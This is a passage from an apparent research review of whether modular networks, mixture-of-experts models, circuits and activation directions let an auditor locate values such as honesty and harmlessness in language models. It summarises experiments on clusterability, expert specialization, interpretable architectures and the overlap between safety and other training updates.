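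The n-cut can also be low for uninteresting reasons. Some networks scored close to zero because a few neurons were disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks. They also note that their definition uses only the weights, not the data or the network's activity.

### Training a network to score well

Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to be modular by adding clusterability to the usual objective:

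L = L_CE − λC

L_CE is the ordinary prediction error, and λ sets the weight given to clusterability. Golechha and colleagues chose the clusters arbitrarily, cutting each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons before training, because starting from better clusters made no lasting difference.

This works very well as a way of raising the score. Two epochs of fine-tuning took Pythia-70m from 0.60 to 0.98 with two clusters, and from 0.24 to 0.97 with four. A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113 perfectly while every one of its components became completely clusterable. Since developers can get a nearly perfect score so easily, a high score is only worth something if it brings other benefits. Golechha and colleagues looked for them with three tests:

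- One cluster on: they set the activity of all other clusters to zero. If the network still recognizes trucks, the remaining cluster is sufficient for trucks.
- One cluster off: they silence a single cluster. If the network stops recognizing trucks, that cluster is necessary for trucks.
- Effective circuit size: they repeatedly remove connections that don't help with a given class, and report what share of the network's parameters is left.

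### How the verdict on specialization changed

In the first version of their paper, from February 2025, Golechha and colleagues reported that clusters specialize. In their CIFAR-10 network, one of the four clusters was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer, and another for recognizing trucks. They showed these results only for the network trained with the clusterability loss. If a layer is divided into four blocks in any way, some blocks will probably matter more than others for recognizing deer, so these results alone could not show that the loss caused the specialization.

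In July 2025 Golechha and colleagues published a new version, titled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. It added the missing comparison with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, tests of Gemma-1B on chemistry questions, and further single-cluster tests on GPT-2 and Pythia. They now concluded that clustered models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones but are no more specialized by task.

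The GPT-2 result in the first version counts how many of the four clusters fail on an input when each is the only one switched on. The count was one or two for most inputs in the modular model, and often three or four in an ordinary model. The first version treated this as the number of clusters each input needs. But a count of one means that any of the other three clusters can handle the input by itself, which makes them duplicates, close to the opposite of specialists. The clusters also divided only the feed-forward layers, so attention and the rest of the shared trunk kept running in every test and may account for much of the performance.

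The result on circuit size still held. On average, circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 61.25% more parameters than those in the clustered one. It isn't obvious where this difference comes from. The clustered layer has 4,096 weights (64 × 64), compared with 262,144 in the layer before it, so unless the circuits are only a couple of percent of the network, most of the difference must be in weights that the loss didn't directly affect.

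Smaller circuits would help with readability by giving an auditor less to inspect, but they don't help with selectivity, since two classes can have small circuits that are largely the same. Golechha and colleagues also measured circuit size only in simple models, because removing connections one at a time takes a lot of compute.

### When separation does produce specialization

Béna and Goodman approached the problem from the other side, by building separation into a network and measuring how much of it was needed before the parts specialized. Their structural score, Q, compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected if someone rewired the network at random. For two equal modules with a fraction p of all possible connections between them,

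Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q runs from 0, when everything is connected to everything, to 0.5, when the modules are completely separate. Béna and Goodman's 2021 experiments, with 100 neurons in each module, gave these thresholds:

| Connections present between modules | Q | Specialization |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 11% | 0.40 | Starts to increase substantially on one of three measures |
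| 1% | 0.49 | Starts to increase on the other two |

A network can therefore reach 70% of the maximum modularity score while its modules have hardly any division of labor. Even at 1%, 100 connections remain in each direction, although the task requires the modules to exchange only one bit.

In a later study, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used modules of 25 neurons and varied the conditions. They again found only weak specialization at values of Q above 0.4. Several things made it stronger:

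- Separable inputs. When the two digits were strongly correlated, the modules didn't specialize, because knowing one digit already revealed a lot about the other.
- Scarce resources. Specialization rose as they reduced the number of neurons and connections.
- Separate input pathways. When both modules saw both digits, they specialized much less, and mainly when each module was too small to recognize both.
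- A narrow bottleneck before the output, which forced the modules to do more of the work themselves.

Value modules meet few of these conditions. They all receive the same prompt, and a single question can involve all three values. Low rank limits an adapter, but the adapter can use a trunk with billions of parameters, so resources are hardly scarce. But developers usually train each value module on its own data, which may encourage specialization. Béna and Goodman didn't test this effect, because they trained both modules together on one task.

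Specialization also varied while a single network was running. When the modules had many connections between them, specialization fell as soon as they began to communicate, and with noisy inputs it kept falling at each step. If only one digit had appeared so far, both modules specialized in that digit. So a score that an auditor computes at one point in an answer, such as the first word, may not apply to the rest.

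### Scores from activity and from ablation

A modularity score can also be based on a network's activity as it runs. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tested the clusterability loss this way on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules and recorded which module was most active for each image. They calculated the mutual information between that module and the image's class, which is zero if the two are unrelated and at most ln 4, or about 1.39.

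The ordinary network scored 0.036 and the network trained for clusterability scored 0.049, so concentrating weight inside clusters barely changed which classes activated which module. A third network, trained with Rossigneux and Haroun's own method, scored 0.649. During training, this method passes on only the most active module's output, and extra loss terms reward having one module clearly most active for each image and using the modules evenly overall. It doesn't constrain the weights or assign classes to modules, but some modules came to respond mainly to dogs or vehicles. The three networks were about equally accurate, at 58–59%.

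However, activity can be misleading. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same rewards in which all four modules stayed on. Its activity was still organized by class, but the modules didn't work reliably on their own because they had learned to depend on each other. An auditor who looked only at activity would have judged both versions specialized.

Ablation is a more direct test of this dependence. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to its dominant module, removed one module at a time, and measured how far accuracy fell on that module's own classes and on all others. The specialization score in the table below applies Béna and Goodman's formula to those two drops. The last column shows how evenly the classes are spread over the four modules, where 4 is perfectly even.

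| Network and layer | Drop on own classes (points) | Drop on other classes (points) | Specialization score | Effective number of modules that own classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.22 | 21.64 | 0.20 | 3.39 |
| Clusterability loss, second layer | 37.40 | 15.50 | 0.41 | 2.48 |
| Competition, second layer | 22.38 | 11.39 | 0.33 | 3.99 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.90 | 13.13 | 0.20 | 3.32 |
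| Clusterability loss, third layer | 24.48 | 10.59 | 0.40 | 1.71 |
| Competition, third layer | 27.32 | 9.17 | 0.50 | 3.99 |

The ordinary network was not trained to have modules, but removing an arbitrary block of its second layer still hurt the block's own classes by 10.58 points more than the others. The network trained by competition had almost the same gap, 10.99 points, although its activity score was 18 times as high. Part of the gap is probably built into the test, because each class is assigned to the block that is most active for it, so removing that block also removes the most activity for that class. This is why the missing control in Golechha and colleagues' first version mattered so much.

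The table is consistent with their revised verdict even though the clusterability loss doubled the specialization score, because the loss also concentrated the classes in fewer modules, especially in the third layer. If one module does most of the computation for every class, most classes will belong to it, and removing it will do much more damage than removing a nearly idle one. The score will then be high even though the modules don't divide the work much. Only the competition network scored higher than the ordinary one while spreading the classes evenly.

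### Circuits in language models

Even if a language model has no designed modules, an auditor might hope to find the parts that carry out a task. Interpretability researchers call these parts a circuit, and usually check that removing it harms performance on the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether removing a circuit harms its own task more than others. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic and multiple-choice science questions, in five models.

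Circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks were mostly not specialized for their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points.

The reason is that the circuits largely consist of the same components. If two circuits each contained a random 10% of a model, they would share 1% of it and together cover 19%, an overlap of about 5%. The real overlap was roughly ten times as high. In an earlier version of the study, which covered seven models, Li and Subramani separated the shared components from those that only one task used. Removing the shared components from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on addition by about 97 points and on other tasks by about 38. Removing the components specific to addition lowered accuracy by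 about 83 and 18 points, so addition does have some important components of its own. For the science questions, removing the shared components lowered accuracy by about 37 points on the questions and 35 on other tasks, and the specific components were much less selective than those for addition.

Honesty probably resembles the science questions more than addition, because it applies to almost any subject and doesn't require a distinct calculation. If so, a circuit for honesty at this level would consist mostly of parts the model needs for everything. This is an extrapolation, since none of the six tasks involved a value.

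Li and Subramani got a different result when they built circuits from individual neurons. Removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons were far less consistent across examples of the same task, with reuse of about 4%, compared with 78–89% for the larger components. Neither kind of circuit gave an auditor parts that were both specific to a task and consistent across examples. Li and Subramani add that their results apply less directly to methods that steer a model along a direction in its activity, because those methods don't remove whole components.

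### Which scores an auditor can rely on

Weight-based scores are the least useful for value modules. No weight connects one adapter directly to another, so three adapters in separate files count as perfectly clustered whatever they learned. TrinityX's modules would score well, even though its harmlessness module improved truthfulness more than harmlessness. A low score doesn't rule out specialization either. Saha and colleagues separated two functions that shared the same neurons, and Béna and Goodman cite other studies in which specialized functions emerged without modular structure.

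Activity scores are better for deciding where to look. They require little computation on real conversations and could show, for instance, that the honesty module is hardly active when people ask about the company's products, but they don't establish that the module is responsible for the answer.

Ablation scores, such as an effect matrix, come closest to measuring what an auditor wants to know. But they need a control, as the ordinary network in Rossigneux and Haroun's experiment shows. For adapters, a good control would be an adapter of the same rank trained on neutral instructions. This would show, for instance, how much of the helpfulness gain from each TrinityX module comes from instruction training in general.

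Removing modules one at a time can also miss functions that several modules share. If three of GPT-2's four clusters can each handle an input alone, switching off any one of them may change nothing, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that none of them matters. Béna and Goodman make a similar point about neuroscience, where damaging a single brain region can give a biased picture of what it does. An auditor would therefore also have to remove several modules together, which brings back some of the work that modularity scores were supposed to avoid.

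## What observation of mixture-of-experts models shows about specialization

There is far more evidence about specialization in mixture-of-experts models than in systems with value modules, because many mixture-of-experts models are public and anyone can record which experts process which tokens. But developers train these experts together on the same mixed text, without assigning them specialties. Observing them therefore shows how a network divides its work on its own, and which measures of that division are reliable. It can't show whether a module trained separately on honest answers stays specialized.

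Separate training may well affect how experts specialize. In *Self-MoE* (2024), each expert learned its own domain before the experts were combined, and the router then sent coding tasks mainly to the coding expert and knowledge tasks mainly to the knowledge expert. None of the studies below looked for an honesty expert. The closest they come to studying a value is their work on the refusal of harmful requests.

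### Which experts the router uses

The best-known early finding comes from *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), which describes a model with eight experts per layer, two of them active for each token. Its developers compared which experts the router chose for different kinds of text in the first, middle and last layers. They were surprised to see no obvious pattern by topic, apart from a marginal difference for one collection of mathematics problems. The router's choices depended more on syntax. It always sent indentation in code to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers, and neighbouring tokens often shared experts.

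Mixtral's experts may have been too few and too large to specialize. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares routing on harmful and harmless prompts, and finds fewer apparent "safety experts" in Mixtral than in models with more, smaller experts. Routing also depends on context as well as the current word. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which studied very small experts, found that when the same token appears in different contexts, 86% of the experts it goes through are different.

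Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for groups of experts that receive a large share of the routing weight whatever the subject. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have 64 or 128 routed experts per layer, on the MMLU exam questions, sorted into nine domains, and averaged the routing weight each expert received in each domain. A layer's "standing committee" is the set of experts that rank near the top in more than 80% of domains and best combine a high rank with a steady one. In the layers they present as representative, committees of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight. The 70.5% went to four of the 64 experts in a deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and an even split would have given those four 6.25%.

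The method probably exaggerates how much the domains share. By default, Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each question. MMLU questions all use the same multiple-choice format, so a law question and a chemistry question may well end with the same word. Committee membership also depends on how many experts the router can use. When Wang and colleagues reduced that number in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained.

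They then tested whether the committees matter by suppressing a committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and redistributing its weight to other experts. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer. But they did not compare this with suppressing random experts, or other experts that the router uses equally often. In the test with the lowest score, the model still answered 62% of the questions, but only about 5% of those answers were correct, while guessing among four options would get 25%. This suggests that the intervention disrupted the model's ability to produce an answer at all, so the result is little evidence of what knowledge the committee stores.

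### Cleaner neurons and narrow operations

Experts can receive text from every domain and still do something specific with it. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared neurons in 12 models, some with experts and some without (dense models). They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 58 concepts from neuron activity. The concepts included parts of speech and elements of code and LaTeX typesetting. If a probe needs only one neuron to detect a concept, that neuron is probably not shared among many unrelated concepts.

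In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough, while dense models usually needed several. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than a seven-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts also had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6%.

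However, the comparison is biased toward mixtures of experts. Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any layer and any expert, which gave OLMoE 1,024 candidates (16 layers of 64 experts) and a dense model only one per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted.

Next, a language model labelled whole experts. For each expert, it read the 20 passages in which the expert's output was largest, along with the words that output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX. Another, near the start of the network, completes chemical names ending in "-amine" or "-ase". A second language model used each description to predict which passages the expert was active in, and most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8.

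To check the labels against the model's predictions, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. For an expert thought to complete idioms, a sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", and they measured how much the expert contributed to predicting "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor in its layer or among the top eight. Since OLMoE runs only eight experts per token in each layer, being in the top eight means little more than that the router selected it. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped the expert 80% of the time, but this control is weaker evidence than it looks because the router would skip a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time.

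### Experts that serve many small domains

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) suggest in *RouterInterp* that most experts can't be summed up in a single description. They studied OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that represent a model's activity with a few features from a large dictionary. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

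An expert's 20 features should fall into one group if it served a single domain, and into about 16.6 groups if features were assigned to experts at random. The averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, so experts are more coherent than chance but closer to random assignment than to a single domain. For example, one expert responds both to C++ preprocessor commands and to herbs and spices.

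Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. The second is that developers usually penalize a router for using experts unevenly. When a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router can use experts evenly only by spreading each subject over many of them.

Lasy and colleagues also retested the labelling method from Herbst and colleagues' *The Expert Strikes Back*, and its F1 scores fell to 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Their own method, which gives the language model examples for up to 45 features per expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60. Much of the fall comes from a harder test. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so a scorer that always answered "active" would get an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made only 15% of the passages active,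 which lowers that baseline to 0.26. But they also found that the descriptions for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored exactly zero. A label based on an expert's 20 strongest activations can describe those accurately and still miss most of what the expert does.

This also applies to refusal. Lasy and colleagues cite a study in which switching off a small set of experts reliably turned refusals on or off. They point out that such a result shows these experts take part in refusing, but not that they do nothing else.

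### Domain neurons inside shared experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialization in neurons and then asked which experts contain them. They used six models, including OLMoE and three generations of Qwen3, and nine groups of text: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version, plus code. For each group, they scored every neuron by

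I = ‖w‖ × √(Σ (p × a)²)

Here a is the neuron's activity on a token, p is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert, and w is the vector the neuron adds to the expert's output. The sum runs over all tokens in the group. A neuron that fires strongly inside an expert with almost no routing weight therefore scores low.

They selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each group. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of their selected neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different groups and about 6% by chance. They then kept only the neurons selected for exactly one group and looked for experts that held more of a group's exclusive neurons than expected. These "enriched" experts made up 13–23% of all experts and held 66–83% of the group's exclusive neurons.

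This is real concentration, but it doesn't give each domain its own experts. With nine groups, those percentages mean that an average expert is enriched for between one and two groups and also contains neurons that matter to others. The router tends to send a group's text to the experts enriched for that group. Those experts' share of the traffic was higher for their own group than for other groups, by 4 percentage points in the oldest Qwen model and 26 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

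Format mattered almost as much as content. On average, an open-ended and a multiple-choice sample with the same content shared only 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 61–67%. If the same is true of honesty, an auditor who looks for it only with multiple-choice questions could miss much of what makes a model honest in conversation.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked neuron scores through training. Between successive checkpoints in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, the median rank correlation was 0.94 in one model family and 0.84 in another. In later training it was above 0.99, with the largest change in the first round of fine-tuning. Developers try to instil most of an assistant's values in this later training, so it probably adjusts existing neurons and rarely gives a value its own expert. However, these scores would not reveal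 whether a neuron had started doing something different while contributing the same amount.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each study measured. Suppose an expert processes 1,000 tokens, with the following invented numbers:

| Tokens | Number | Typical size of the expert's output |
|---|---|---|
| Common words such as "the", in every subject | 600 | 1 |
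| Words from a dozen unrelated small topics | 300 | 2 |
| Closing brackets in LaTeX | 100 | 10 |

Four methods would describe the expert differently, and all four descriptions would be correct. Counting tokens, as in *The Illusion of Specialization*, would make it a generalist. *The Expert Strikes Back* would label it a bracket closer, because its 20 strongest passages would all involve LaTeX. The features that predict when the router selects it, as in *RouterInterp*, would include the dozen small topics. Adding up squared output sizes, as in the neuron scores of Zhou and colleagues, would make it look specialized in mathematics, because the brackets account for 10,000 of the total 11,800, or 85%.

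Wang and colleagues found that the top experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B are largely the same across domains, with an average overlap of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Zhou and colleagues found their largest difference in traffic in the same model. The results most likely conflict because Wang's group looked mainly at the last token of exam questions in English, while Zhou's group looked at whole documents that included code and Chinese. Whole documents are the better guide for an auditor, because a model can be dishonest at any point in an answer.

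None of these measures shows what the model would lose without the expert, since other experts may close brackets too. The evidence from ablation is more limited. In the most informative experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed half of the neurons in Qwen3's experts. When they used text from eleven domains to choose which neurons to keep, the model scored 4.00 on a test of Python programming. When they used only the five domains that involve writing out answers, it scored 66.80 and kept 80% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests. Which neurons are kept therefore matters a great deal, even though they are scattered across shared experts.

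### How sparse routing reduces superposition

Small artificial networks help explain how an expert's neurons can each respond to a single feature while the expert as a whole handles unrelated ones. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added experts and a router to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. One dense network represented 20 features in six dimensions, so any feature it stored could interfere with any other. The matching mixture had three experts with two dimensions each and ran one expert at a time, so features could interfere only within the same expert. If the experts handled seven, seven and six features, the number of pairs that could interfere would fall from 190 to 57.

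The router also reduces the computation needed to give a rare feature its own neuron. In a dense network, that neuron would waste computation on every input without the feature, so it is more efficient for several rare features to share one. A router avoids much of this waste by skipping experts that an input doesn't need. With 100 features and the total size held constant, dividing a network into 4, 10 and then 20 experts brought the number of features per dimension closer to one. But the dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the divided networks at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

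Even in this simple setting, many experts did not specialize. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with ten experts each, and 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly. They also show that a mixture could in theory avoid superposition completely with a separate expert for every combination of features that can occur together. With 100 features and up to ten active at once, that would take about 17 trillion experts.

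Lasy and colleagues further argue that if only features in the same expert can interfere with each other, the best routing groups features that rarely occur together, such as C++ commands and spices. Sparse routing can therefore make individual neurons easier to interpret while making the features within each expert less related.

### Architectures designed to be readable

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) presents MoE-X, an architecture designed to make experts easier to read. Each expert uses an activation function that sets negative values to zero, which reduces the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166. The router estimates from the weights which experts would activate the fewest neurons, and selects those.

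Yang and colleagues tested the design on transcripts of chess games, where what a neuron seems to represent can be checked against the actual board position. Their reconstruction score, which measures how well the board can be recovered from neuron activity, was 0.608 for a dense model, 0.734 for an ordinary mixture of experts and 0.840 for MoE-X. The activation function alone reached 0.829, so the new router added little. Results in language modelling were mixed. On one collection of web text, the small MoE-X had higher perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than an ordinary mixture, 19.42 against 18.36, while the medium version had lower perplexity, 14.78 against 15.43.

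*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses a very large number of experts, 262,144 per layer. Storing them all separately would take too much memory, so one version stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves and combines them in every possible way. This version scored about two percentage points lower on average across eight benchmarks than dense models of similar total size trained on the same amount of text. Another version, which splits the experts differently, scored about one point lower.

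Shared halves also make the experts less independent, because changing the weights of one half changes 512 experts. Yang and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Monet did worse than an ordinary dense model in their chess tests, recovering 0.528 or 0.482 of the board depending on the version. However, they developed a rival design, and their comparison covers only chess. Park and colleagues label one Monet expert "Chemical Compounds", and it responds to SO2 and HClO. But it also responds to "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which appear to be names for mixtures in a nutrition study, so it may be responding to the notation more than the chemistry.

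The newest of these designs, from *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026), lets each expert read the whole input but write to only one of the layer's 768 output positions. Of the 768 experts, 38 are active for each token. In an ordinary mixture, every active expert adds a full-width vector to the same output, so experts with different jobs can interfere with each other's results.

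Mankash and colleagues compared readability by having a language model describe what each output position responds to and then rate how well the description fitted new passages. Because vague descriptions can fit almost anything, they also rated how well a description of a different position fitted the same passages. The specificity is (r − q) / (1 − q), where r is the rating for the correct description and q is the rating for the wrong one.

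| Model | Correct description (r) | Wrong description (q) | Specificity | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 2.220 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 2.417 |

The ordinary mixture has the best raw rating. It also has the worst specificity, because its descriptions fit other positions almost as well. Its outputs were no more readable than a random rotation of those outputs, which scored 0.289. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports cleaner neurons, but these are inside the experts, before their outputs are added together, so the two results are compatible.

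Making the outputs readable considerably reduces predictive performance. The ordinary mixture had a much lower loss, though it also had 33% more parameters and used 3.3% more computation. Mixture of Wide Experts did slightly better than the dense model with about the same computation, but it stores 2.6 times as many parameters. All of these models are small, with at most 364 million parameters.

Adapters, including TrinityX's, add their outputs to the same vector, as ordinary experts do. Mankash and colleagues compared this kind of mixture with one that has separate output positions, using an artificial task with 32 hidden causes. Both routed inputs by cause about equally well, but only the mixture with separate positions kept the causes mostly apart in its output. Sending each question to the right value module would therefore not be enough to keep the modules' effects separate.

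### Readable experts and named values

Readable parts don't always correspond to concepts people have names for. Mankash and colleagues recorded seven output values from one example of a refusal and added them whenever a detector flagged a request as hazardous. The test requests used matching sentences to ask how to build either an explosive or something harmless, and each reply already began with "I am". The model's next word could begin a refusal in 99 of 100 hazardous cases and 9 of 100 harmless ones. But six of the seven output positions had labels related to auxiliary verbs, contractions, negation and similar function words, and every successful intervention made the next word "not".

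Someone searching those labels for harmlessness would have found only descriptions of grammar. The test also stopped after one word, so it can't show whether the model would have refused. Honesty could be even harder to find, because it often depends on small choices of wording, such as "is" or "may be". An expert that promotes "may" could be easy to interpret and still contribute to honest caution in one answer and evasion in another.

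An auditor who fails to find an honesty expert therefore has no evidence that the model is dishonest, and an expert whose label suggests honesty is little evidence that the model is honest. Even with an accurate description of every expert, an auditor would need to find out which combinations of experts produce honest answers, and whether the model uses the same combinations for exam questions as in conversation.

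## How much different values overlap inside one model

An auditor can expect to find honesty in one place only if the model represents it separately from its other values. Several studies have tested whether single models trained on everything at once do this. The studies don't involve separately trained adapters, but their results matter for adapters too, because every adapter depends on a trunk trained this way.

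### Three measures of overlap

The most common measure compares two directions in a model's activity. To find a direction for honesty, researchers run the model on honest and dishonest responses, average its activity over each set, and subtract one average from the other. They do the same for a second value and compute the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

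The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, although the angle is 73 degrees.

A second measure compares weight updates, the changes that training makes to a weight matrix. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, break each update into perpendicular directions and rank these by how much of the change they account for. They keep the leading directions, up to a chosen share of the total change. If the columns of Q1 and Q2 are the k1 and k2 directions kept from two updates, then

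overlap = ‖Q1ᵀQ2‖² / min(k1, k2)

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap expected by chance is max(k1, k2)/d, where d is the number of dimensions.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the leading directions of two updates are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, and squaring it gives an overlap of 0.36. Two random directions would overlap by 1/2 on average, so these updates overlap less than chance. If we keep both directions from each update, each set covers the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, as it would be for random updates. The measure shows whether two kinds of training change the same directions, but squaring discards the sign, so an update that makes a model more honest has an overlap of 1 with its exact reverse.

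The third measure is the number of components that different values share. Researchers rank a model's attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens, by how well each head's activity predicts a value, then compare the top-ranked heads for different values. If each top group contains 15% of the heads, two unrelated groups would share about 15% of their members.

### How the choice of examples changes the result

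In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) found directions for 21 workplace values, such as innovation and confidentiality, in three small models. They first compared responses that followed all the values relevant to a situation with responses that violated them. These directions were very similar, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.94. They then varied one value at a time by leaving it out of a prompt that listed the others, and the cosines fell to between 0.09 and 0.45, ignoring sign. Because the models hadn't changed, much of the original overlap came from using the same pairs of responses for many values.

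Mittal and colleagues found it hard to vary one value alone. They kept a pair of responses only if omitting a value from the instructions made the model stop following it and both responses still followed at least half of the other values. For Qwen2.5-7B, 384 of about 2,965 pairs passed, partly because the model often follows a value without being told to. The more distinct directions also didn't give independent control over the values. In two of the three models, adding only the directions relevant to a situation produced slightly fewer fully compliant answers than adding one fixed blend of all the directions.

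The measured overlap between two values can also depend on the method used to find their directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the difference between averages with a direction taken from a trained classifier. For honesty, the two directions nearly coincide in a Llama model but are 37 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.80) in a Qwen model.

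### Safety shares its directions with ordinary learning

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety training changes a few identifiable directions, which developers could protect. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They examined two kinds of safety update: the full change from a base model to its published, aligned version, and the change from fine-tuning a base model only on safe answers. They then trained the resulting models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers.

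Every pair of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most in the aligned models, and the mathematics and safety updates overlapped most in the models trained only on safe answers. If safety had its own directions, the safety and harmful updates should have overlapped most, since they change the same behaviour in opposite ways. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the shared directions serve learning in general. They got the same pattern when they trained one model for safety with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

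The first of these results may partly reflect how the updates were made. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same settings, whereas the alignment update came from a company's much longer training process. This can't explain the second result, because the mathematics and safety updates had different starting points.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tested what the directions do. They took an update and kept only the part that lay along half of the alignment update's directions, choosing either the leading half or a random half. The table shows how much of the original change in behaviour remained, calculated from their published scores:

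| Model | Mathematics gain, leading half | Mathematics gain, random half | Harmfulness gain, leading half | Harmfulness gain, random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama-2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

The leading directions preserved more of both changes than random directions did, which supports the conclusion that they aren't specific to safety. But in four of the five models, the advantage was larger for harmfulness. In Llama-2 7B, it was 31 points for harmfulness and 10 for mathematics. The mathematics figures are rough because the scores are rounded and some of the gains were small. Still, the results are consistent with a weaker claim, that these directions matter for all learning and somewhat more for safety.

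When Ponkshe and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and then removed the alignment directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together, so the removal didn't isolate safety. The useful part of the training taught a skill, so the experiment shows how hard it is to separate a value from a capability. It doesn't measure how much harmlessness and helpfulness overlap.

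### When one kind of value distorts another

Overlap is clearly a fault when it makes a model misjudge something. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's moral and grammatical ratings of the sentences were almost uncorrelated (0.05), while the correlation for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water.

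A second set of sentences mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked what it was worth. These correlations show what each model's ratings followed:

| Model | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Economic ratings with actual price | Economic ratings with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
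| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Moral content distorted the grammatical and economic ratings, but grammar and price had almost no effect on the moral ratings. An effect matrix can reveal this asymmetry because it has a separate entry for each direction of influence, whereas the cosine between two values, such as honesty and harmlessness, is the same in either order.

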